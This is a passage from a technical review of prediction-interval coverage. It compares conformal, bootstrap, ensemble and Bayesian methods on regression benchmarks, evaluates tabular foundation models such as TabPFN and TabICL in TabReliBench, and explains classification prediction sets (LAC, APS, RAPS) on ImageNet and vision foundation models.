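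| Approximate Gaussian process | 93.1% (89.1–97.9%) | 90.0% (89.2–90.4%) |

Without calibration, quantile regression averaged 90.0% coverage, but its coverage was 81% on a small dataset of city traffic and almost 100% on the naval data.

The methods with a noise term mostly had coverage above the nominal level, sometimes with much wider intervals. On the naval data, deep ensembles had 99.5% coverage with intervals 1.92 standard deviations wide, compared with a width of 0.20 for a random forest with conformal calibration, which had 90.0% coverage.

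### What calibration repaired

The conformal step brought average coverage to between 89.0% and 91.3% for every method on every dataset, with one exception. Even plain dropout's coverage on the power plant data rose from 35% to 90%.

The exception was the exact Gaussian process on the naval data, which had only 85.9% coverage after calibration. Its coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Given the sizes of the calibration and test sets, chance alone should have produced a standard deviation of only about 0.75 points, close to what the other calibrated methods showed on that dataset. If the procedure runs correctly, the conformal guarantee rules out such a persistent shortfall, so a numerical problem is a more likely cause than chance.

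Calibration also did not make coverage accurate on every split. The traffic dataset has 135 rows, which leaves 54 for calibration and 27 for testing. On this dataset, the calibrated methods' coverage had a standard deviation of six to eight percentage points across splits.

It also did not ensure that the intervals were useful. Two of the datasets record the number of comments on Facebook posts and blog posts, where most posts get few comments and a handful get many. Dropout and deep ensembles with predicted noise had 96% to 97% coverage on them before calibration, but their intervals were about a hundred times as wide as those of other methods. Dewolf and colleagues considered the widths nonsensical and left them out of the results. The calibrated versions had 90% coverage, but their widths were still too extreme to report.

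The loss function helps to explain this. These networks learn a noise variance that matches the squared errors, and one post with thousands of comments can contribute more squared error than thousands of ordinary posts. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss, which grows only in proportion to the error, and its calibrated version had 90% coverage on the Facebook data with a width of just 0.29.

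Dewolf and colleagues found that removing the predicted noise made the interval widths reasonable again, but coverage then fell below the target. They also suggest that huge intervals may reflect the uncertainty about extreme posts better than modest ones, because a model has almost no information about such posts.

The baseline for judging the other widths was an interval that ignores the features and runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the outcomes. On the power plant data, this interval was 3.49 standard deviations wide, compared with 0.73 for calibrated quantile regression. On data from a Tennessee study of student achievement, the widths were 3.24 and 3.10. Coverage was correct on both datasets, but using the features hardly narrowed the interval on the Tennessee data.

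### What calibration cost

Calibration uses cases that could otherwise be used for training. On robot-arm data called puma32H, uncalibrated quantile regression already had 90.8% coverage with a width of 0.86. After calibration, coverage was 89.9%, but the intervals were 26% wider, at 1.08, because the network had been trained on half as many cases. Calibrating a method that already has the right coverage can therefore make its intervals worse, but a user needs held-out data to check the coverage.

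When Dewolf and colleagues used 75% of the data for training and 25% for calibration, instead of equal halves, the intervals became 7% narrower on average and average coverage did not change significantly. But a smaller calibration set makes the coverage of any one fitted model less predictable. For the traffic data, the calibration set would shrink from 54 cases to 27, and the standard deviation of true coverage would rise from about 4.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

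They then used the whole training set for both purposes. Coverage fell sharply for some models because errors are smaller on training data than on new data. For example, if errors were Gaussian and half as large on the training data as on new data, intervals calibrated to 90% coverage on the training data would have 59% coverage on new data.

There are safer ways to use every case for both training and calibration. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random resample of the data, so every case has some trees that never saw it. Those trees' errors on that case, called out-of-bag errors, can be used for calibration. Dewolf and colleagues note that this simple version has no formal proof, but they expect it to tend to overcover because out-of-bag errors are usually too large. Cross-conformal prediction applies a similar idea to any model.

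### Bootstrap and cross-conformal intervals

Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks*, compared 20 ways of building 95% intervals. They used all ten UCI datasets and a set of rotated handwritten digits whose angle the network had to predict. For each dataset, they tested on 100 random cases and repeated this ten times, so each coverage figure has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

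Cross-conformal prediction with 20 folds works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into 20 parts. For each part, train a network on the other 19 and record its errors on the part left out.
2. For a new case and a candidate outcome, compute the share of each network's recorded errors that are larger than the candidate's distance from that network's prediction.
3. Average the 20 shares, and include the candidate in the interval if the average is at least 5%.

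Every case therefore helps to train 19 networks and calibrate one, and no network is calibrated on its own training data. But averaging the shares weakens the coverage guarantee. Each share is a valid p-value, meaning that for the true outcome it falls below 5% at most 5% of the time. An average of p-values is not necessarily valid, although twice the average is. In general, a nominal 95% interval is therefore guaranteed only about 90% coverage.

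The bootstrap methods train 1,000 networks on random resamples of the training data. The "pivot" version uses the average prediction ± 1.96 standard deviations, where the squared standard deviation is the variance of the networks' predictions plus the average squared out-of-bag error. The "percentile" version adds a randomly chosen out-of-bag error to each network's prediction and uses the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the interval's limits. Unlike the plain ensembles of Kompa and colleagues, both versions account for noise in the data.

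The results below are averages over the eleven datasets. A relative width of 1 would mean that a method had the narrowest intervals of all 20 methods on every dataset.

| Method | Networks trained | Average coverage | Lowest | Highest | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 94.5% | 91.9% | 96.1% | 1.39 |
| Full conformal | 10,001 | 94.9% | 93.9% | 96.3% | 1.16 |
| Cross-conformal, 20 folds | 20 | 96.6% | 94.2% | 99.6% | 1.13 |
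| Percentile bootstrap | 1,000 | 97.8% | 94.8% | 100% | 1.27 |
| Pivot bootstrap | 1,000 | 97.9% | 95.0% | 100% | 1.33 |

Split and full conformal prediction had coverage closest to 95%, but Contarino and colleagues recommend the cross-conformal method, which had narrower intervals than split and needed far fewer networks than full. Its coverage was above 95% despite its weaker guarantee. The method leaves out the true outcome only if the average of 20 shares is below 5%, and an average is less likely to be extreme than a single share.

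The formula for the pivot bootstrap suggests why its intervals were too wide. A single network's out-of-bag error already includes both the noise and that network's model error, and the method then adds the spread between networks. But the interval is centred on the average of 1,000 networks, which is more accurate than any one of them. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, each network's error has a variance of 0.25, and averaging removes that error almost completely. The method then uses a variance of 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 when the correct figure is about 1, which gives 98.4% coverage at a nominal 95%. If the network error is as large as the noise, coverage is above 99.9%. This would fit the naval data, where every bootstrap interval contained the outcome.

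The extra width did raise coverage for some groups. In the Boston housing data, pivot intervals had 95% coverage for neighbourhoods that border the Charles River, where homes cost more than average. Of the split and cross-conformal methods, one had 79% coverage and the other 86%, but the paper's text and table disagree on which was which. In the energy data, split conformal intervals had only 81% coverage when the network predicted a heating load between 20 and 30 units. Both examples are based on few test predictions. The river figures come from 81, some of them for the same neighbourhoods.

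Contarino and colleagues also tried a score based on how common each error was estimated to be, rather than on its absolute size. This made the conformal intervals 5.8% narrower on average but sometimes lowered their coverage. On the song dataset, split conformal coverage fell from 93.9% to 87.6%.

### How much the network matters

Before comparing the methods, Contarino and colleagues tested 54 network designs on each UCI dataset, varying the activation function and the number and size of the layers. The design did not significantly affect the coverage of split conformal intervals on any dataset, as the theory predicts, but it often affected the coverage of the pivot bootstrap.

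Interval width depended on the design for both methods. Networks that fitted better generally had narrower intervals, but the network or ensemble with the smallest prediction error did not have the narrowest valid intervals on any of the eleven datasets. Choosing a network for accuracy, as Kompa and colleagues did, may therefore not give the narrowest valid intervals.

For each dataset, Contarino and colleagues then used the design with the narrowest valid intervals. They had chosen it using cases that could appear again in the final tests, which may have made the final widths slightly too favourable. For ten of the eleven datasets, that design came from split conformal prediction, so it may have suited the conformal methods better than the bootstrap.

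Conformal calibration also works with models other than neural networks. In the tests by Dewolf and colleagues, a random forest with conformal calibration had the narrowest calibrated intervals on five of the ten datasets.

### Why the rankings differ

All three studies included the concrete, naval and power plant datasets, and all three tested some kind of ensemble:

| Dataset | Plain ensemble, nominal 95% (Kompa and colleagues) | Deep ensemble, nominal 90% (Dewolf and colleagues) | Pivot bootstrap, nominal 95% (Contarino and colleagues) |
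|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 58.5% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Naval | 80.4% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Power plant | 40.1% | 94.0% | 97.9% |

The plain ensemble apparently leaves out the noise, the deep ensemble predicts it, and the pivot bootstrap adds it to a model error that it has already counted. The networks and training procedures also differed, so the table is not a controlled experiment. But in the dropout comparison by Dewolf and colleagues, which is close to a controlled experiment, the noise term alone raised average coverage from 62% to 94%.

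The same method can have very different coverage in different studies. Both Kompa and colleagues and Dewolf and colleagues tested Gaussian processes with the same type of kernel on the naval data. Coverage was 99.9% at a nominal 95% in one study and 78.2% at a nominal 90% in the other. The software, noise model and fitting procedure can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

The studies agree more closely about conformal prediction. In both comparisons that included it, the average coverage of split conformal intervals was within about half a percentage point of the nominal level, whatever the network. Kompa and colleagues did not test conformal prediction, but mention adding a conformal step to approximate Bayesian methods as possible future work.

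Their best result, for SVI, has less support because it rests on one study with nine datasets. Dewolf and colleagues left out most Bayesian neural networks because the choice of priors and approximations depends heavily on the problem, and Contarino and colleagues tested only bootstrap and conformal methods. Intervals without noise, by contrast, failed again in Boruah's 2026 tests on steel.

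## Do tabular foundation models give reliable intervals?

All the networks in those comparisons learned each dataset from scratch. Developers instead pretrain a tabular foundation model once, on many tables, and then keep its weights fixed. To predict on a new table, the model takes in the rows with known outcomes and the features of the new case, and returns a probability distribution for the missing outcome. Researchers have mostly judged these models by the accuracy of their predictions, but several studies from 2026 also measured how often their intervals contain the outcome.

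### From a table to an interval

Many of these models learn from artificial data. A program picks a random mechanism that links features to outcomes, with some noise, and generates a table from it. The network receives the table with some outcomes hidden and predicts a distribution for each of them. Training then adjusts the weights to give the true values more probability. After a very large number of tables, the network approximates a Bayesian calculation. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* describes its target, the posterior predictive distribution, which one can write as

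p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the table of known cases, φ is a possible mechanism, and p(φ | D) is the probability of that mechanism given the table. Each mechanism includes noise, and averaging over mechanisms includes uncertainty about which one is correct, so the resulting distribution accounts for both, unlike the spread of a plain ensemble.

TabPFN, a widely used family of these models, divides the range of outcomes into bins and gives each bin a probability. Suppose it gives a flat these probabilities:

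| Price (million kroner) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.0–3.5 | 3% |
| 3.5–4.0 | 17% |
| 4.0–4.5 | 45% |
| 4.5–5.0 | 28% |
| 5.0–5.5 | 7% |

A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. The lowest bin contains 3%, so the interval starts 2/17 of the way into the next one, at about 3.56 million. By the same reasoning, it ends at about 5.14 million. Real models use far more bins. TabICL, another model family, predicts the quantiles directly and uses the pinball loss in training. If a distribution has two separate peaks, a user can also take only the most probable values, which may form two short intervals with a gap between them.

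None of this guarantees coverage, because the calculation is right only if the real table resembles the artificial ones and the network approximates the formula well. A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel has the same problem, although the prior here is much broader. In one simulated example with skewed noise, TabPFN needed a nominal level of about 96.8% for its regions to contain 95% of the outcomes.

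### Coverage in TabReliBench

TabReliBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in October 2026, covers 160 classification and 81 regression datasets from OpenML, a public repository. For each of five random splits, they draw at most 10,000 rows and use half for training, so no model learns from more than 5,000 rows. They test eleven foundation models without tuning them. Seven of these models return distributions for regression.

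The comparison models are BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small decision trees; RealMLP, a neural network; and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The comparison includes RealMLP and XGBoost with both fixed and tuned settings, and both models predict 199 quantiles of the outcome.

Without calibration, the foundation models' nominal 90% intervals had median coverage close to 90% and were much narrower than BART's. Worst-slab coverage, the coverage in the worst band of feature space, was lower than marginal coverage for every model, but only slightly for TabPFNv3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo. Zhao and colleagues choose the band on one half of the test set and measure its coverage on the other half, so the search does not create the gap. But each band uses a single feature and has to contain about a fifth of the cases, so the test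 could miss much lower coverage in smaller groups or in groups defined by several features.

The table shows medians over the 81 regression datasets. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, here divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes; lower is better. The coverage error is the sum of the absolute deviations of marginal and worst-slab coverage from 90%.

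| Model | R² | CRPS | Coverage error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causilo | 0.885 | 0.143 | 5.0 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.871 | 0.145 | 5.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.866 | 0.152 | 5.5 |
| TabPFNv3.5 | 0.881 | 0.134 | 5.6 |
| TabDPT1.3 | 0.888 | 0.148 | 5.8 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.864 | 0.144 | 6.1 |
| TabPFNv3 | 0.869 | 0.135 | 6.1 |
| BART | 0.846 | 0.195 | 9.8 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 0.846 | 0.168 | 11.3 |
| RealMLP | 0.820 | 0.213 | 11.5 |
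| XGBoost, tuned | 0.736 | 0.244 | 23.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.570 | 0.363 | 34.9 |

Even perfect intervals would have some sampling error here. A table of 1,000 rows leaves 250 cases for measuring coverage, with about 50 in the worst band, so chance alone would give an error of about 5 points. With 10,000 rows, chance would give about 1.5 points. The foundation models' errors of 5 to 6 points may therefore be largely sampling error, depending on how many of the datasets are small.

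Judging by their OpenML identifiers, about 20 of the 81 regression datasets belong to one series of artificial tables, each with 1,000 rows and generated from a variant of the same formula. Each table counts as a separate dataset in every median, and the series may suit models that were pretrained on artificial tables. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals don't account for related datasets.

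XGBoost had the widest intervals and still undercovered severely. Its R² of 0.57 suggests that its predictions were poor enough for even wide intervals to miss often. This probably reflects the set-up more than XGBoost in general. The model had to learn 199 quantiles in at most 256 rounds of tree-building, and it was far closer to the other models in the classification tests, where it predicted ordinary class probabilities.

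### Rankings and classification

No model was best on every measure. In regression, LimiX-2 had the best average rank for R², TabPFNv3.5 for CRPS, and Causilo for coverage error at the 90% level. LimiX-2 returns no distribution for regression, so a user who chose it for its accuracy would get no intervals. TabICLv2 had the worst average rank for R² of the nine foundation models that predict numbers, but its marginal coverage error at the 80% level ranked best of all.

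For classification, Zhao and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the coverage of prediction sets. The median gap between a model's confidence in its top label and its actual accuracy was 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points for the foundation models, 2.9 for tuned XGBoost and 4.5 for BART. Median accuracy differed less, at 89.0% to 90.5% for the foundation models and 88.0% to 89.3% for the others. The best-ranked model again depended on the measure, with LimiX-2 first for accuracy, TabPFNv3.5 for the Brier score and Causilo for this version of ECE.

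In classification, predicted probabilities tended to be poorly calibrated on datasets that were hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of each case's nearest neighbours that had a different label. Across datasets, this share had a correlation of −0.78 with accuracy and 0.64 with ECE. Users who see such overlap between classes have reason to check the probabilities especially carefully. There was no comparable warning sign in regression, because the dataset properties associated with poor predictions differed from those associated with poor coverage.

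### Can a user foresee poor coverage?

Zhao and colleagues split the variation in each score into parts. For dataset d and model m,

score = overall mean + effect of d + effect of m + interaction of d and m

Suppose one model has coverage errors of 2 points on dataset A and 6 on dataset B, while another has 4 points on both. Both models average 4 points, so there is no model effect. Half of the variation comes from the datasets, because B is harder on average. The other half is interaction, because the first model does better on A and the second does better on B.

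Among the foundation models, most of the variation came from the datasets. They tended to predict well or badly on the same tables, but their coverage errors had a larger interaction. Some of that interaction reflects the luck of the random splits, so Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of it would recur on new splits of the same data:

| Score | Interaction, share of variation | Share after removing split noise | Repeatability of a five-split average |
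|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (classification) | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.93 |
| R² | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.85 |
| Marginal coverage error | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0.72 |
| Worst-slab coverage error | 26.0% | 4.9% | 0.19 |

The repeatability of worst-slab coverage is 0.19, even after averaging five splits. A repeatability of 1 would mean that new splits gave the same differences between models. So if one foundation model has better worst-slab coverage than another on a particular dataset, the difference is mostly luck and a poor reason to choose that model.

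They then tried to predict the scores on unseen datasets from properties of the training data, such as the number of rows, the skewness of the features and the strength of the relation between features and outcome. These properties predicted the foundation models' average accuracy, R² and CRPS fairly well, but hardly predicted coverage error. For almost every score, they also failed to predict which foundation model would do better than the others. A user can therefore guess in advance whether a table will be hard to predict, but has to measure coverage on held-out rows.

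Coverage errors tended to be larger on tables with few training rows, especially relative to the number of features. Sampling error must explain part of this correlation, because each table is split in half, so a small training set always comes with a small test set.

### Larger ensembles and conformal corrections

Foundation models often average several predictions, for instance from copies of the table with the columns reordered or rescaled. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of predictions in the average from 1 to 32. As the number increased, median accuracy rose for all eleven classification models and CRPS improved for all seven regression models, with most of the gain coming from the first few predictions.

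Calibration improved less consistently. PIT–KS, which measures calibration at all levels at once, improved for only three of the seven models. It is based on the quantile level at which each outcome falls in its predicted distribution. If a model is well calibrated, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PIT–KS is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of a perfectly even spread. Several models moved closer to 90% coverage as the ensemble grew, but their intervals also became wider.

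Zhao and colleagues also tested nine conformal corrections on the seven regression models and BART, at four nominal levels from 80% to 95%. Four use a single threshold for the whole dataset, including basic split conformal prediction and conformalised quantile regression (CQR). The other five vary the correction with each case's features, for example by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one.

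Marginal coverage was easier to correct. The four global corrections and two of the adaptive ones each clearly reduced the marginal error in 24 to 27 of the 32 combinations of model and level. BART benefited most because its original intervals were too wide. CQR brought its coverage down to about 90% and made its intervals considerably narrower, but they were still wider than those of every foundation model. The foundation models changed less. TabPFNv2.5 and TabPFNv3 had slightly too little coverage, so CQR widened their intervals.

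None of the nine corrections clearly reduced the worst-slab error in more than 10 of the 32 cases. Basic split conformal prediction increased it in 30, as expected, since it replaces the model's varying interval widths with a constant one, as in Boruah's study of steel. BART's worst-slab coverage fell after most corrections, since its overly wide intervals had raised coverage there too.

The adaptive methods were meant to help with this problem, but they have few relevant calibration cases in any one region. One of them, posterior conformal prediction, increased the marginal error in 29 of the 32 cases. Averaged over the models, 14% of its intervals were infinite at the 80% level and 44% at the 95% level.

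These tests took the calibration cases from the test set, so the models kept all their training rows. In practice, a user with a fixed number of labelled rows has to hold some back from the model for calibration. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* tested this trade-off with TabPFNv3 and TabICLv2. Reserving more rows for calibration could bring marginal coverage closer to nominal, even though the predictions became less accurate. This finding is more favourable to calibration than that of Zhao and colleagues. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, since TabPFNv3 was one of the two models whose intervals were too narrow in TabReliBench.

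### Other comparisons from 2026

The evidence is less favourable to foundation models when they are compared with networks built to predict distributions. Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, compared two versions of TabPFN-2.5 and one of TabICL with many other methods on 39 datasets, using between 50 and 20,000 rows. On their main score, which measures how close the whole predicted distribution is to the truth, a foundation model came first on 82% of the datasets with 50 rows, 92% with 1,000 rows and 75% with 20,000.

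On calibration, however, the two TabPFN versions ranked worse as datasets grew. Their average PIT–KS ranks were 4.4 to 4.6 with 50 rows, among the best, but between 7 and 9 with 5,000 rows or more. The measured coverage of their 90% intervals showed a similar trend. The best-calibrated method was usually a mixture density network, a neural network trained from scratch on each dataset to predict a combination of several Gaussian distributions.

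TabPFN may have dropped in rank because the other methods improved faster as the data grew, so the drop doesn't show that its coverage got worse. The result is also consistent with TabReliBench, which stops at 5,000 training rows and includes no mixture density network. In a separate test on galaxies, TabPFN remained competitive in coverage and PIT–KS with 50,000 training rows. Its distributions were better than those of every other method, even when the others were trained on 500,000 rows.

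Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, studied how the score used in training affects the distribution a model learns. Even proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently. In their example, one forecast is slightly wrong everywhere, and another is exactly right except in a narrow region, where it is far off. Squared error ranks the slightly wrong forecast best of five, while a score that gives less weight to large errors ranks the other above it. When they fine-tuned TabPFN on various scores, the version trained on a given score often did not do best on that score.

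They also measured the absolute coverage error at levels from 20% to 95%. Among the models without a conformal step, TabICL's coverage stayed close to nominal at every level, while the other baselines had large errors, especially around the 60% level. Conformal methods that adjust the interval to the estimated difficulty of each case also had low errors throughout, so accurate marginal coverage is not unique to foundation models. But on simulated data with two separate clusters of outcomes, TabPFN's distribution showed both clusters and the conformal distributions did not.

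*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a larger benchmark maintained by the same researchers, covers 101 regression datasets with at most 2,400 training rows each. It reports that adding a conformal step to TabICLv2 did not improve the model's interval score or its other proper scores. Calibration also had little effect on most foundation models in TabReliBench. If the intervals are already about right, a correction estimated from limited data can improve them only slightly and adds some error of its own.

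Results were similar in geology, where engineers push a probe into the ground at a few places and have to infer the soil in between. *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) tested TabPFN on this task with artificial cross-sections of the ground, where the truth is known everywhere. At a nominal 90%, TabPFN's intervals had 89.2% coverage, and those from kriging, the standard interpolation method and a form of Gaussian process, had 90.8%. TabPFN's intervals were about 38% narrower than kriging's on average. Monte Carlo dropout, used in a third model, again performed badly, with 13.9% coverage.

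### Small tables, random splits and familiar data

Most of this evidence comes from small tables. Zhao and colleagues started with the 51 datasets of the TabArena leaderboard and added others with at most 500 columns. Larger tables can require too much memory. On a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, both TabPFN versions that Izbicki and Rodrigues tested failed on a dataset with 20,000 rows and 384 features.

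TabReliBench also excludes time series and splits every dataset at random, so its training and test cases are exchangeable by design. In forecasting, exchangeability isn't guaranteed. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) compared TabPFN-TS, a version of TabPFN for time series, with a foundation model designed to account for time. On electricity prices, at nominal levels from 20% to 80%, TabPFN-TS had too little coverage more often than the other model.

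Another weakness of public benchmarks is that a model's pretraining data may include their tables. This cannot happen directly if the pretraining data are all artificial, as *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) notes for the original TabPFN. But *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that benchmarks can still influence such a model indirectly, when developers use them to choose between designs. Several foundation models rank differently on TabReliBench than on the TabArena leaderboard. Zhao and colleagues suggest overfitting to the leaderboard as one possible reason, along with differences in the data and the test procedure.

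For models that learn from real tables, the measured overlap between evaluation and pretraining data depends on the search method. *FlexTab* (2026) compared 158 evaluation tables with the roughly 300,000 tables in its model's pretraining data. A search for identical rows found matches for eight of the 158, four of them from TabArena. A looser comparison, based on numerical summaries of whole tables, suggested that almost every evaluation table had an estimated overlap of more than 50% with at least one pretraining table.

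Developers can filter benchmark data out of the training set, but only for the benchmarks they have in mind. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) describes a version of TabPFN trained further on real tables. Its developers used only tables with more than 10,000 rows, because all their evaluation tables were smaller. That rule doesn't exclude the tables used in TabReliBench or ScoringBench, because those benchmarks draw small samples from large tables.

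*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the next version, Real-TabPFN-2.5, used a stricter filter, which compared the training tables with TabArena and the developers' internal benchmarks. Some overlap with other benchmarks remained. *TabFORGE* (2026) reuses the same 43 training tables and lists one called "fried". A dataset of that name is also in ScoringBench, where Landsgesell and colleagues test Real-TabPFN-2.5. TabReliBench also has a dataset of that name, but its regression tests appear to use the version of TabPFN-2.5 without the extra training on real tables.

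One dataset out of 101 can hardly change an average, and the credit-risk study found no sign of an advantage. A foundation model pretrained on real data ranked fifth of nine on both datasets that overlapped with its pretraining, the same as its median rank across the benchmark. However, these checks measured only overlap or predictive performance, and none compared interval coverage on tables seen in pretraining with coverage on new ones. If a model has partly memorised a table, its errors there will be unusually small, and its intervals may contain more of the outcomes than they would on new data.

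## What does coverage mean in classification?

A classifier usually gives every possible label a probability. A simple way to turn these probabilities into a prediction set is to add labels, from most to least likely, until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − α. If a model gives a patient's four possible diagnoses the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the total is 0.70 after one label, 0.90 after two and 0.96 after three. The 95% set therefore contains three diagnoses, and the 90% set contains two.

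Because the method adds whole labels, their total probability usually exceeds the target. The three diagnoses include the true one 96% of the time if these probabilities are correct, but coverage could take any value if they are wrong.

### Coverage and accuracy

Kompa and colleagues built 95% sets in this way for up to seven methods on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On ordinary test images, the results were:

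| Dataset | Classes | Coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | above 99.7% | 1.03–1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96–99% | 1.26–1.60 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 93–97% | 10.6–15.5 |

Ensembles and dropout had at least 96% coverage on all three. In the same paper's regression tests, their intervals apparently left out the noise and missed more than a third of the outcomes. They probably did better in classification because a classifier's probabilities already describe the noise, so averaging them over several networks accounts for both noise and model uncertainty.

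However, high coverage on easy datasets is weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates. A set built this way always includes the model's most probable label, so its coverage cannot be lower than the model's accuracy. If a model classifies 97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, it exceeds 95% coverage even if every set contains only one label. Kompa and colleagues describe coverage on familiar data as a reflection of accuracy. That applies less to ImageNet, where a standard network's most probable label is correct only about three-quarters of the time, so any further coverage must come from the other labels in the set.

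Some researchers leave out datasets that are too easy. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) excludes the Caltech101 dataset because most of the paper's models are more than 90% accurate on it, and the paper's target coverage is 90%.

### The simplest conformal score

Split conformal prediction works for classification as it does for regression, but with a different score. The simplest one is often called LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier":

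1. For each of n calibration cases, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label.
2. Let d be the k-th smallest score, with the same k as in regression.
3. For a new case, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − d.

If d is 0.95, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.05, so the patient above again gets three diagnoses. The rank argument guarantees marginal coverage whether or not the probabilities are correct. If they are correct, LAC also produces the smallest possible sets on average, as Dabah and Tirer (2024) point out in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*.

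LAC's sets are small partly because it includes too few labels in hard cases. Suppose the model gives each of 25 labels a probability of 0.04. None reaches the 0.05 threshold, so the set is empty, even though the user needs a long list here.

Empty sets also appear when the model's accuracy is higher than the target coverage. Dabah and Tirer made 90% sets for CIFAR-10 with a network that was right 94.6% of the time. The LAC sets contained 0.91 labels on average, so at least 9% of images got an empty set. The method had to leave out some correct labels to bring coverage down to 90%. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* therefore compares methods only at target error rates below the model's own error rate.

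### Adaptive prediction sets

Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020 to make coverage more even between easy and hard cases. The score of a label y is cumulative:

s = (total probability of all labels more likely than y) + u · p(y)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each case. The threshold d again comes from the scores of the true labels in the calibration set, and the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most d. In effect, this corrects the total probability at which the simple method stops. If sets with a total probability of 93% contain the true label in 90% of calibration cases, 93% becomes the cutoff for 90% sets.

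The random term prevents the overshoot. With d = 0.95, the third diagnosis in the example has a score of 0.90 + 0.06u, so it enters the set only if u is below about 0.83. If the probabilities are correct, coverage is then 0.90 + 0.83 × 0.06 = 95%, not 96%. But the same patient may get two diagnoses or three, depending on u. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions* shows that the coverage guarantee doesn't need the random term, and the sets in its tests were smaller when u was a tiny constant.

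APS sets can be very large when there are many labels. On ImageNet, a classifier gives hundreds of labels tiny probabilities, and their order is mostly noise. If the true label is sometimes far down the list, APS has to raise its threshold, which adds many unlikely labels to other sets too. To discourage this, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, introduce RAPS, a regularised version of APS that adds a penalty of λ to the score of the first label after rank r, 2λ to the next, and so on. The user chooses λ and r.

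They first applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. At the 90% level on ImageNet, two of their nine networks gave these results:

| Method | Coverage, ResNet-152 | Labels per set, ResNet-152 | Labels per set, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to 90%, no conformal step | 89.5% | 9.8 | 75.4 |
| APS | 90.0% | 10.4 | 89.1 |
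| RAPS | 90.0% | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Same number of labels for every image | 90.0% | 2.6 | 6.3 |

APS produced larger label sets than a crude baseline that lists the same number of top labels for every image, while RAPS produced slightly smaller sets than that baseline.

The penalty has a cost for hard images, as the next table shows. It groups the ResNet-152 test images by the size of their sets, with r = 5:

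| Labels in the set | APS (λ = 0) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 88% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| 2–3 | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| 4–6 | 91% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| 7–10 | 93% | 91% | 71% | – |
| 11–100 | 94% | 86% | 59% | – |
| 101–1,000 | 97% | – | – | – |

APS covers hard images too often and easy ones slightly too rarely. A heavy penalty does the opposite. At λ = 1, no set can have more than five labels, and the largest sets have only 83% coverage. (The 59% comes from only 22 images.) A light penalty gives the most even coverage, and Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest choosing λ to achieve this.

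Grouping images by set size avoids the need to measure coverage for each exact image, which is the classification version of conditional coverage. Coverage for each image is an odd target because the label of a clear photograph doesn't vary. A clear photograph of a flamingo always has the label "flamingo", so even a perfect classifier could cover it exactly 90% of the time only by returning "flamingo" with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

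### Newer vision models

Large pretrained vision models have smaller sets, but their coverage still varies widely between classes. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 17 of them. They kept each model fixed and trained only a final layer to predict the labels. The table shows four ImageNet results at the 90% level, including a conventional network trained only on ImageNet's own labels:

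| Model | Labels per set: LAC | APS | RAPS | Coverage of worst class: LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | 1.87 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 37% | 52% | 38% |
| DINOv2, largest | 1.18 | 4.08 | 1.44 | 24% | 46% | 35% |
| CLIP | 3.03 | 9.50 | 3.73 | 43% | 56% | 42% |
| Conventional network | 2.36 | 38.75 | 4.46 | 42% | 50% | 41% |

The largest DINOv2 model had the smallest sets in the table and also the worst-covered class. A user who compared only marginal coverage and set size would choose this model with LAC. Searching for the worst of 1,000 classes exaggerates the problem, as with worst-slab coverage. But if every class had a true coverage of 90% and 25 test images, the lowest measured coverage would be about 67% by chance, far above the observed 24%.

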